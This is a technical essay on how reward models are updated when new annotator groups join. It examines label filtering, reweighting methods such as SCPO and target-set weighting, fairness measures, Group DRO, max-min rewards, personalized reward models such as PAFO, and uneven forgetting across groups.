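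The paper calls this rule conservative, and it is in the sense that it keeps some labels that contradict the old model, HPSv3. That model orders only about three quarters of the held-out pairs as the annotators did. Those pairs come from the filtered set, so roughly a quarter of the labels that passed the filter contradict HPSv3 and were kept because Qwen3-VL agreed with the annotator. When an annotator disagreed with HPSv3, Qwen3-VL's output determined whether the label was kept. The test set was filtered too, so the reported accuracy can't show what was lost by filtering.

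Such a filter could remove all of the newcomers' disagreement. Suppose newcomers label 10,000 pairs, with one label per pair, and as a group disagree with the incumbents on 1,000 of them. Suppose also that each label has a 10% chance of being a slip and that both judges always prefer the incumbents' choice. The filter then removes 900 slips on undisputed pairs and 900 sincere labels on disputed ones. It keeps 8,100 sincere labels on undisputed pairs, plus 100 slips on disputed pairs that match the incumbents' view by accident. The remaining 8,200 labels look very clean because they all agree with the old model, but they no longer show where the newcomers disagreed.

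Similar filters are common for text. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) recommends using a reward model's scores to remove noisy pairs from public preference datasets. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several cleaning methods. In one, a committee of public reward models votes on whether each label is wrong. Another trains eight reward models on the new data and treats the 10% to 40% of pairs with the weakest support for the chosen response as mislabeled. This second method is safer for newcomers if the developer runs it on their pairs alone, because a preference that most of them share will not look like an error. It could still remove preferences held by a minority of the newcomers.

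Some developers reverse suspect labels instead of discarding them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. When they added rejected pairs with the labels flipped, their best model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The large automatic stage of their filtering contained no pairs that people had originally labeled, so this result isn't evidence that flipping people's judgments is safe. In the calculation above, flipping would turn 900 sincere disagreements into 900 extra labels that agree with the incumbents.

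### Telling a slip from a difference of taste

Differences of taste are common even within one pool of annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to matters such as length, format, technical level or a vague prompt. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. This is good evidence that taste matters but weaker evidence that carelessness is rare, because none of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the question or clicked at random, and someone looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement can usually find one.

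In the calculation above, a single label that contradicts the incumbents is equally likely to be a slip or a sincere disagreement. If three newcomers judge every pair and slip independently, all three will contradict the incumbents on about 729 of the 1,000 disputed pairs and about 9 of the 9,000 undisputed ones, so about 99% of unanimous contradictions will be sincere.

Repeated judgments have helped separate real disagreement from mistakes in other tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, which noise alone can't explain. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes work that checks whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Annotators who are asked the same question again should repeat a stable opinion but usually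 won't repeat a slip.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model to estimate annotators' reliability from agreement within their own group. The model assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that annotator $j$ gives that label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise picks one by personal habit. Fitting the model estimates the groups' labels and every $\theta_j$ together, so a newcomer who contradicts the incumbents but agrees with other newcomers is rated reliable. In simulations where a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority, the estimated reliabilities had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everybody.

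The method needs many labels per item when a group is small. When the simulated minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item recovered the minority's view with 92% accuracy. At 10%, even 15 labels per item weren't enough to match that. On real ratings, cleaning the labels this way improved predictions of what people find polite but made no significant difference for what they find offensive. The model also treats anyone who disagrees with their own group as unreliable, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale.

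Newcomers can agree with one another and differ from the earlier annotators without having different tastes, because a badly translated instruction would push all their labels in the same direction. Written reasons can expose this kind of error, and annotators for the Community Alignment dataset explained 44% of their choices. For factual questions, checkers can compare labels with the facts instead of with the old model. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of having people check labels. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, the resulting reward model's average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each pair, it rose to 74.2.

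A developer who has already filtered the newcomers' labels can still audit the filter by showing a few hundred rejected pairs, without their labels, to other newcomers. If these annotators mostly make the same choices, the filter has been removing labels that reflect the newcomers' taste.

### SCPO and the weight of a contradiction

In June 2026, Oh, Deepak and colleagues proposed SCPO in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. The method takes the opposite approach, treating labels that contradict the existing reward model as the most informative. The researchers trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on judgments from PRISM, so this is one of the few tests with real people from new populations. They used an existing reward model, which they call global, as both the starting point and the reference.

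For each pair, the method first computes how far the global model scores the response the annotator preferred, $y^+$, above the other one:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-).$$

It then keeps the pair only if $\sigma(\Delta) < \tau$. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.5, the surviving pairs are those on which the global model contradicts the annotator. Next, each surviving pair gets a weight,

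$$W = \min\big(e^{\Delta/\beta},\, 1\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls. Training multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by $W$. With $\beta = 1$, a pair counts for 0.61 if the preferred response trails by half a point, 0.14 if it trails by 2 points and 0.007 if it trails by 5.

The weight reverses the usual effect of the Bradley-Terry loss, under which a pair's initial pull, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, is strongest where the model is most wrong. For a contradicted pair with $\beta = 1$, the weighted pull is

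$$e^{\Delta}\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \sigma(\Delta).$$

A pair scored in the wrong order by 2 points would ordinarily influence training with a strength of 0.88. The weight reduces this to 0.12, the same as for a pair already in the right order by 2 points. The newcomers therefore have the least influence where they differ most from the old model.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries with the study's smaller reward model. The global model contradicts the annotators on about 41% of the test pairs, and the study calls these pairs country-specific. The last column can be calculated approximately from the other two.

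| Training | All pairs | Country-specific pairs | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weighting alone | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filtering alone | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Both, before tuning | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Both, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Filtering alone leaves the model less accurate than chance overall. The model's original ranking was wrong on every remaining pair, so a simple way to fit the data is to reverse its scores in general, even where the annotators agreed with them. This is forgetting in the strict sense, and the filter causes it by removing the pairs that would have prevented it. The tuned version raises $\tau$ to 0.7, which readmits pairs where the global model mildly agrees with the annotator.

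Tuning raises accuracy by 0.7 points overall but lowers it by 12 points on the country-specific pairs. Oh and colleagues accept this loss because they think very high accuracy on those pairs may be a sign of bias. The selection itself helps on this model, since a random selection of the same size, with the same weighting, reached only 60.3% on all pairs. The advantage disappeared on a larger reward model, where tuned SCPO scored 61.8%, plain fine-tuning 62.9% and the global model without further training 62.6%.

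They give two reasons for trusting small contradictions more than large ones. Disagreement over a near-tie may reflect a subtle but genuine cultural difference. And if some labels are errors, those that contradict a strong consensus are more likely to be wrong. Their most extreme examples include an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray program code, which few people could sincerely prefer, but also an unflattering opinion about New Zealand's National Party, which some New Zealanders surely share.

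The obvious objection is that this method uses a model of the incumbents' tastes to grade the newcomers. Oh and colleagues say they don't assume that the global model is correct, but the formula treats it as correct whenever the contradiction is large. The *Diverging Preferences* study by Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score two responses about as far apart when annotators are split as when they agree, so a confident score is poor evidence of a consensus. The global model may also be wrong on many of the 41%. Even within a single pool of contractors, InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted the preferences of labelers outside their training data on 30% of pairs.

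PRISM also records how strongly people felt, but the weight doesn't take this into account. One Canadian rated an answer about Nietzsche 92 out of 100 and the alternative 52, but that preference got a weight of only 0.25. A Chilean rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, and that preference got a weight of 0.5. Weighting by the annotators' own ratings would have problems, since people use rating scales differently, but the newcomers would at least determine the weights themselves.

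### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

Filters and weights act only on the labels annotators give to the answers they are shown, and those answers usually come from language models. For the Community Alignment study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language, with four answers to choose from. Two answers were hand-picked to represent opposite ends of a scale of values, a third was hand-picked as a balanced answer, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

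The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Within every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales, but the 21 language models' answers hardly varied. Their English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Their French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way, but less strongly, and some models' Hindi answers leaned towards tradition and security.

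Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably make the values in their answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, without saying which values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. On average, the share of sets with a traditional-leaning answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-leaning answer rose from 30% to 53%.

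They then tested whether training could pick up a preference for each end of the two scales. Language models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 different models, expressed the target value hardly more than before. Those fine-tuned on the new candidates won around 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model. GPT-4o labeled the data by choosing whichever answer better fitted the target value, so the test simulates populations with uniform tastes. GPT-4o also judged the results, and the test used language models, not reward models. But the test isolates the effect of the candidates, since the prompts and the labeling rule stayed the same.

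The problem may be worse when a developer updates an existing reward model, because that model has often helped to train the language model that writes the candidates. Suppose every candidate in the two-group example is equally blunt and contains no local examples. The two candidates in each of the newcomers' pairs then have the same value for both features, so the loss on those pairs is the same at all weights, and the reward model stays at (1, 0) however many newcomers take part.

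Adding more varied candidates can change which of the existing answers ranks first, because pooled training behaves like a Borda count. It also requires a definition of variety, which here came from a language model. In the Community Alignment dataset, three of the four opening candidates come from the new method and one is an ordinary answer, so annotators can still choose what the model would otherwise have written.

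### Weighting towards a target set

A developer can also let a small set of trusted pairs determine how much every other pair counts. In October 2026, Driss and colleagues did this for reward models at scale. Let $w$ be a list of weights, one per training pair, $\theta(w)$ the model that results from training with those weights, and $L_{\text{target}}$ the loss on the trusted set. The method looks for

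$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big).$$

The method trains for a while, calculates how a slightly larger weight on each pair would have changed the target loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. A pair gains weight if training on it helps to predict the target set, whether or not its label matches an old reward model's prediction.

A reward model trained in the ordinary way on comparisons from Arena's users had a loss of 0.663 on held-out mathematics, science and coding pairs, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that scores every pair as a tie. Weighting the training comparisons for a target set of 6,796 similar pairs lowered the loss to 0.557. When the researchers mixed in data from suspected bots, weighting for a target set of expert-level prompts offset most of the drop in performance.

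The same mechanism would lower the weight of people whose tastes differ from those in the target set, because the calculation doesn't distinguish a bot from a dissenter. In the two-group example, if newcomers supply a share $s$ of the target pairs, the best weights give a bluntness weight of $1-2s$, the same result as pooling with that share. As with a validation set that tunes a merge, the number of training pairs has no effect. An evenly split target set gives a bluntness weight of 0 even if the incumbents supplied nine tenths of the training pairs, and a target set of only incumbents' pairs gives the newcomers' view on bluntness no weight.

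The developer at least makes this choice openly, and the target set can be small. Driss and colleagues compared ways of using a limited supply of science pairs alongside general data. Reserving 250 science pairs as the target and training on the rest always worked best, even compared with training on all of them. If this carries over to new populations, a few hundred carefully collected pairs from newcomers might protect the rest of their labels better than any filter.

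To avoid storing a weight for every pair, the researchers also learned a rule that computes the weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses. The rule worked on new comparisons and for larger reward models. A developer could therefore apply an existing rule to newcomers' labels as they arrive. But if the target set used to fit the rule predates the newcomers, other people's judgments will determine how much the newcomers' labels count.

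## Which groups gain and lose accuracy, and by what standard is that fair?

After the update, the developer can measure how well the new reward model predicts each group's judgments, but whether the result looks fair depends on the measure. Suppose incumbents and newcomers judge the same 1,000 held-out pairs, agreeing on 700 and disagreeing on 300. The old model orders 665 of the agreed pairs correctly and matches the incumbents' judgments on 270 of the disputed ones. The table compares the old model with three possible updates.

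| Model | Agreed pairs right (of 700) | Disputed pairs ordered the incumbents' way (of 300) | Incumbents' accuracy | Newcomers' accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 665 | 270 | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24 points |
| Fewer errors | 693 | 270 | 96.3% | 72.3% | 24 points |
| Even split | 665 | 150 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0 |
| Even split with forgetting | 560 | 150 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 0 |

The two accuracy columns show group accuracy, the share of a group's held-out pairs that the model orders as that group did. An overall average would hide these figures. SCPO's average over seven countries, for example, can rise while the result for one country gets worse.

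The accuracy gap between groups is the most intuitive measure of fairness, but also the easiest to satisfy with a poor model. The last two models are equally good by this measure, although both groups would prefer the one without forgetting. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (Park, Kim and Whang, 2024) reports an extreme case from image classification. A network that learned to read digits a few at a time, without revisiting old ones, had an average accuracy gap of 1.6 points between background colors, but it read 45% of digits correctly. Retraining on all the data gave a gap of 10.8 points and an accuracy of 94%.

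Worst-group accuracy avoids the most serious part of this problem. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy the model achieves on any group. This measure correctly ranks the even split above the version with forgetting. But it also ranks the version with forgetting above the old model, 71.0% to 69.5%, although the change lowers the incumbents' accuracy by 22.5 points and raises the newcomers' by 1.5.

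The third standard compares each group's position before and after the update. It requires a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off, and only the model with fewer errors qualifies. This standard uses the old model as its baseline, and that model reflects whoever the developer happened to hire first. If the developer had hired both groups from the start and trained the even split, moving to the old model's scores would count as harming the newcomers.

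### The limit on a shared ranking

A reward model with one score per response can't satisfy both groups on a disputed pair. Leaving exact ties aside, it satisfies one of them. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which the groups disagree, and $a$ is the model's accuracy on the remaining pairs, the two groups' accuracies add up to

$$A_{\text{inc}} + A_{\text{new}} = 2(1-d)\,a + d \;\le\; 2-d.$$

With $d = 0.3$, the two groups' accuracies sum to at most 1.7, so if they are equal, neither can exceed 85%. If the incumbents keep their 93.5%, the newcomers can reach at most 76.5%, 7 points above their accuracy under the old model. These limits hold for any training method as long as everyone shares one ranking.

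The equation also helps to separate overruling from forgetting. When the model switches to the newcomers' preference on a disputed pair, their accuracy rises by as much as the incumbents' falls, so the sum stays the same. When it gets an agreed pair wrong, accuracy falls for both groups. In the table, the even split moves 12 points from the incumbents to the newcomers and leaves the sum at 163%. In the last row the sum is 142%, a 21-point drop due entirely to forgetting. This method only works if both groups have judged the same pairs.

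The crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each side was unanimous, so the cap under equal treatment would be about 95% for them. The cap is lower when developers test against individual labels, as they usually do, because people within a group disagree too. If 80% of each group's members back their group's choice on every pair, for example, the cap at $d = 0.3$ falls from 85% to 71%. Reward models tested on real people's labels commonly reach accuracies of 60% to 70%, so some of them may be closer to their cap than they look.

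The value of $d$ also depends on the test pairs. If the candidate responses barely differ on the things the groups disagree about, $d$ will be small and the reward model will appear to serve both groups well.

### Parity as a training constraint

Instead of checking for fairness afterwards, a developer can require it during training. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, adapt three conditions from research on fair classifiers. The first is demographic parity. In lending, it would require equal approval rates for all groups, whether or not the applicants are equally creditworthy. In their version, the favorable outcome is that the model prefers the response the annotator preferred. For group $i$ they compute

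$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) \,\big|\, \text{group } i\big],$$

the average probability that the model assigns to the group's actual choices, and they require any two groups' averages to differ by no more than a tolerance $\gamma$. This is a smooth version of equal group accuracy. It has little to do with the lending sense of the term, which ignores whether a decision was correct.

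The second condition, equalized odds, is weaker than its name suggests. As printed, it compares the average probability the model assigns to the preferred response in each group, separately for pairs the model orders correctly and pairs it orders wrongly. Suppose those averages are 80% and 30% respectively in both groups. The condition then holds even if the model is right on 90% of the incumbents' pairs and 60% of the newcomers'. Demographic parity would show a difference of 15 points. The third condition, labeled counterfactual fairness in the paper, requires parity within each level of a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

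Training adds a penalty for each violated constraint and raises it while the violation persists. To save computation, the method compares every group with one reference group rather than with every other group. If the incumbents are the reference, two groups of newcomers can each be within $\gamma$ of the incumbents and still differ from each other by $2\gamma$. Choi and colleagues prove that the gaps in the wider population stay close to the tolerances, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data from the smallest group. A newly added group is often the smallest, so the guarantee is often weakest for newcomers.

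They trained on PRISM, so the groups were real people, but the main results don't include accuracy for each group of annotators, which a developer adding newcomers would need to know. On BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, one small model's bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under a demographic parity constraint, with almost no change in accuracy. The comparison was with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same pairs without the constraint, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the constraint.

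When groups disagree, parity aggregates their judgments without regard to group size. In the table, it requires the even split whether the newcomers are 50% of users or 2%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) turns worst-group performance into a training objective. If $L_g$ is the model's loss on group $g$, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(\theta),$$

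where the shares $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) motivates this with hospital records. A group's share of the data reflects how often doctors ordered a certain combination of tests, and that may change. Annotators' shares of a preference data set are at least as arbitrary, since they mostly reflect a budget.

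Ramesh and colleagues adapted the method to preference training. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), their version gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high and scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in the prompts and labels as well as in the mix of groups.

In the two-group example, the worst-off group's loss is lowest at (0, 1), where both groups have a loss of 0.5. This point is the same whatever the groups' real proportions, and pooling reaches it when each group supplies half the pairs. If the newcomers supply 10% of the pairs, switching from pooling to Group DRO lowers their loss from 1.62 to 0.5 and raises the incumbents' from 0.02 to 0.5. The average loss per pair rises from 0.18 to 0.5, because the incumbents' total loss rises by more than the newcomers' falls.

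In other fields, worst-group and average accuracy can rise together. In an experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% compared with ordinary training, and average accuracy from 55% to 70%. Both can rise if ordinary training neglected groups whose correct answers didn't conflict with those of other groups. But on preference pairs where groups disagree, raising accuracy for one group lowers it for another.

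Another drawback of group DRO is that it can give more influence to the group whose members disagree more with one another, even when both groups lean the same way. Suppose 90% of incumbents and 60% of newcomers prefer response A to response B. With equal shares, pooled training would predict that 75% of people prefer A. But the newcomers disagree among themselves, so their loss can't fall below 0.67, and it is higher than the incumbents' loss at any prediction above 50%. At 50% or below, the incumbents' loss is at least 0.69. Group DRO therefore does best by predicting 60%, the same as if it had trained only on the newcomers. A group of careless annotators would gain influence in the same way. Adding up separate heads has the opposite effect, giving more influence to the more uniform group. A sensible correction to group DRO is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any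 model could reach on that group, which raises the prediction here to 76%.

### Max-min rewards and the choice of exponent

A developer can also apply the worst-off principle later, when the language model learns from the scores. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort annotators into groups by their preferences, fit one reward model per group, and train the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward that any group receives. They motivate this with a theorem about single reward models. Pooled training fits one reward model to a mixture of the groups' preferences. With two groups, the distance between this mixture and the preferences of a group that supplies a share $\eta$ of the feedback is $(1-\eta)$ times the distance between the two groups' preferences. If the minority supplies a tenth of the feedback, the mixture is nine tenths of that distance from the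 minority's preferences and one tenth from the majority's. From the mixture's distance to a group's preferences, they derive a lower bound on the error in the reward model's weights. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far a language model trained with that reward model falls short of the best one for the group, measured by the group's own reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is correct as long as everyone shares one reward. In their demonstration with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored brevity. The example shows neglect of a minority more than a true conflict, since a review can be both short and positive.

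Max-min is the extreme setting of a more general formula. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards $r_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$ as

$$r = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single reward. Suppose two groups have equal weight. One answer gives them rewards of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. With the ordinary average, the first answer scores higher, 5 to 4. At $p = \tfrac12$ the two answers tie, and below that the second scores higher. A developer who thinks max-min is too harsh on the majority can therefore choose a value of $p$ between these extremes, although the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

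All of this requires comparing the groups' rewards on one scale, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide one. Adding 10 to all of the second group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the first answer's rewards become 9 and 11 and the second's become 4 and 14, so the max-min choice switches to the first answer. Xiong and Singh fix the average reward that a chosen reference model earns. This makes the comparison mathematically well defined, but the choice of reference model then influences which group counts as worst off.

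### PAFO and reward models that know who is asking

The $2-d$ limit holds for one ranking shared by everybody. A reward model that takes information about the user as an input can order the same two responses differently for different people, so the limit doesn't apply to it. In June 2026, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used this freedom to look for Pareto improvements. Their model receives a learned vector for each user and some of that user's earlier choices. Training has three steps:

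1. Train a reward model on everyone's pairs. The majority dominates these, so the result serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on a minority group's pairs alone, which gives a specialist for that group.
3. Start a final model from a minority specialist and train it on all the pairs. For each pair it learns both from the label and from the score margin of the specialist for that user's group.

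The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to, but it still needs the user's identity or history.

All the users were simulated. Personal-LLM has 100 users, each of whom scores answers with a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The minority group is the 15 users who agreed least often with the others. DSP has 500 users, each of whom prefers one of five writing styles. Academic style is preferred by 60% of them, business style by 25%, and the other three styles by 5% each.

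| Training | Uses the user's identity | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | No | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized model (P-RLHF) | Yes | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, then minority pairs only | Yes | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Personalized, minority reweighted | Yes | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
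| PAFO | Yes | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Compared with the ordinary model, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and by 43 on DSP. Majority accuracy rose by 3 points on Personal-LLM and stayed level on DSP.

On DSP, PAFO's accuracy exceeds what any ranking shared by all users could achieve. Each test pair sets the user's favorite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. A model that can't distinguish between users has to rank the five styles the same way for everyone on a given prompt. It is then right every time for users who prefer the top style, three times in four for those who prefer the second, and so on down to zero. Accuracy for the minority could reach 75% only if its three styles always ranked first, and the majority would then get 18% at most. PAFO reached almost the same minority accuracy with the majority at 79%.

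Most of PAFO's gain comes from personalizing the model to each user, which other methods also do. The personalized model without PAFO's extra steps accounts for 14 of the 18 points gained on Personal-LLM and 38 of the 43 on DSP. Personalization does not guarantee a gain, though, since two other personalized methods did worse than the ordinary model for the Personal-LLM minority, at 50% and 34%.

Simple reweighting, which counts the minority's pairs more heavily in the loss, achieved about 3 of the remaining 5 points. On Personal-LLM it also helped the majority, and PAFO's lead there amounts to 5 of the minority's 300 test pairs, which could easily be chance. PAFO's lead is clearer on DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's accuracy by 2 points and PAFO didn't lower it. But Zhao and colleagues tried only weights between 1.1 and 1.3. A weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of the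 loss to 19%, and the minority would need a weight of 5.7 to have as much influence as the majority. For a developer with limited resources, reweighting a personalized model looks like the first thing to try.

The row for training on minority pairs alone is close to what happens when a developer continues training on newcomers' judgments. The majority lost 15 points on Personal-LLM and 29 on DSP. The model received information about who was asking, so it could in principle have avoided these losses by keeping the majority's ranking for the majority and learning another for the minority. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues trained the final model to match the majority's specialist on every pair, and minority accuracy barely differed from the personalized model's. The final model apparently needs to learn each group's preferences from that group's own specialist.

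Simulated users are more consistent than real ones, and these results fit poorly with the tests on real people, in which personal weights did not improve on a population average. PAFO's test users were also its training users, so the experiment doesn't cover new users with no history. When many people read the same answer, there is no single user identity to use, so the $2-d$ limit applies again.

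### Forgetting that falls on some groups more than others

An update can barely lower the model's average accuracy for existing annotators while greatly lowering it for a minority of them. The evidence comes from classifiers, where every item has a correct answer, so these losses reflect forgetting rather than one group's judgments overruling another's.

Park and colleagues explain the mechanism with the same first-order approximation that underlies gradient projection. Training on a new example lowers a group's loss if the group's gradient points the same way as the example's, and raises it if the two gradients point against each other. The gap between two groups therefore widens when the loss falls for a group the model already serves well and rises for one it serves badly. In their illustration, a network that knew two classes learned a third that resembled one of them. The new class's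 gradient was at 127 degrees to the similar class's gradient and at 88 degrees, almost perpendicular, to the other's. Accuracy collapsed only for the similar class, even though training replayed old examples of both.

Their remedy gives each new example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to keep both the loss and the differences between groups small. On handwritten digits, this reduced the average difference in error rates between classes from 5.1 to 3.2 points and raised accuracy from 91.2% to 92.5%. On colored digits, the improvement was within the noise. Most of the weights ended up near 0 or 1, so in practice the method discards many new examples. If applied to new annotators' preference pairs, it would be another filter on whose judgments enter the training set.

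*Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, October 2026) studies the problem over a longer and more realistic sequence. Its detectors learned to recognize fake faces from 11 image generators, one after another in order of release, and were trained without demographic labels. The table shows the accuracy gap between groups on images from the first generator, from 0 (no gap) to 1.

| Training | Skin tone | Age | Gender |
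|---|---|---|---|
| First generator only | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| All 11, retraining on all data so far | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| All 11, newest data only | 0.414 | 0.104 | 0.119 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.457 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| Replay (DER++) | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.029 |
| Separate prompts per generator (SOYO) | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.012 |

SOYO prevented forgetting better than the other methods, with an average accuracy of about 93% over all the generators, but it had the widest gap between skin tones. All six continual-learning methods in the study had a wider age gap than training on the newest data alone. This may be partly a floor effect, since a detector that has forgotten nearly everything does badly for everyone. Full retraining, which kept accuracy near 99%, is a more informative comparison, and it left every gap no wider than it was at the start.

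Under replay, small groups suffer largely because they supply little data. Each group's share of the stored examples followed its share of the training data, so the model rehearsed few examples from small groups. The amount of data explains the results of the other methods less well. SOYO learns a separate set of prompts for each generator and sends every image to the set that seems to match best. It chose the right set for fewer than half of the images of people with dark skin and for 50% to 60% of those with light skin, although dark-skinned people supplied more of the data. Elastic weight consolidation protected the weights that mattered for dark-skinned women, who made up 12% of the data, better than those that mattered for women with medium skin tones, who made up 34%.

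Nobody seems to have run this test on reward models. The same mechanisms would apply, because replay buffers and weight importances for reward models also reflect whatever most of the old pairs contain. A developer who reports one accuracy figure for all the old annotators could miss the damage entirely, and checking for it requires knowing something about who they were.

### Whose judgments existing reward models match

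Before updating a reward model, a developer might want to know which groups it already serves badly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models using American opinion surveys and PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall match depended mostly on the model, and on PRISM it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents together, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the surveys. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

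The overall levels may be misleading, because a model that scored all answers alike would appear to match every group whose members disagree fairly well. The consistent order of the groups is more convincing, and it suggests that replacing one public reward model with another won't change who is worst served. However, the data come mostly from 2024, and newer models may differ.

Results for language and culture are less uniform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, in ten languages. The best model averaged 76.5%, with 83% in German and 70% in Arabic. Models generally did better in languages with more training data, and questions about values were the hardest. But English was the best language for one of the top ten models, at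 77.5%, and the worst for another, at 66.8%. Language models wrote the reference answers from cultural guides and similar sources, so the test measures knowledge about a culture more than agreement with its members.

Some audits compare groups by their average scores, a much less reliable measure than accuracy. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models score 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields and treated the fields as occupational groups. In every model, the average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. But Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If a model scored all answers to physics prompts 2 points lower than comparable answers to economics prompts, physicists would still get the highest-scoring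 answer under best-of-N selection. The difference would matter if a developer kept only answers above a fixed score as training examples, because physics would then be underrepresented.

A score difference does matter when the responses depict different people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in an image predict the score that image reward models give it, and that optimizing for those scores changes who appears in generated images. This could happen even if the model predicted every annotator group's judgments equally well.

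Elle also tried stating the user's group in the prompt, the simplest way around the limit on shared rankings. Three phrasings, including an instruction to answer as a member of the group, had very small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them. These reward models had never learned to use such information, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on pairs that identified the user. A developer who wants different rankings for different people therefore has to record who made each judgment when collecting pairs from the new annotators, because that information is hard to reconstruct later.

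## What does each method assume about the right of old and new annotators to decide?

Group accuracy shows which annotators lose influence in an update. Whether they had any claim to that influence depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons, which call for different ways of choosing annotators and combining their labels.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can change any label they dislike. For example, InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

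When judgments are treated as *evidence*, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, in which case the developer needs experts, and agreement among them is a good sign. It may also be what a community believes or values, such as which words it finds offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample and should train on the share of people who chose each answer, because a majority label hides how divided the community is.

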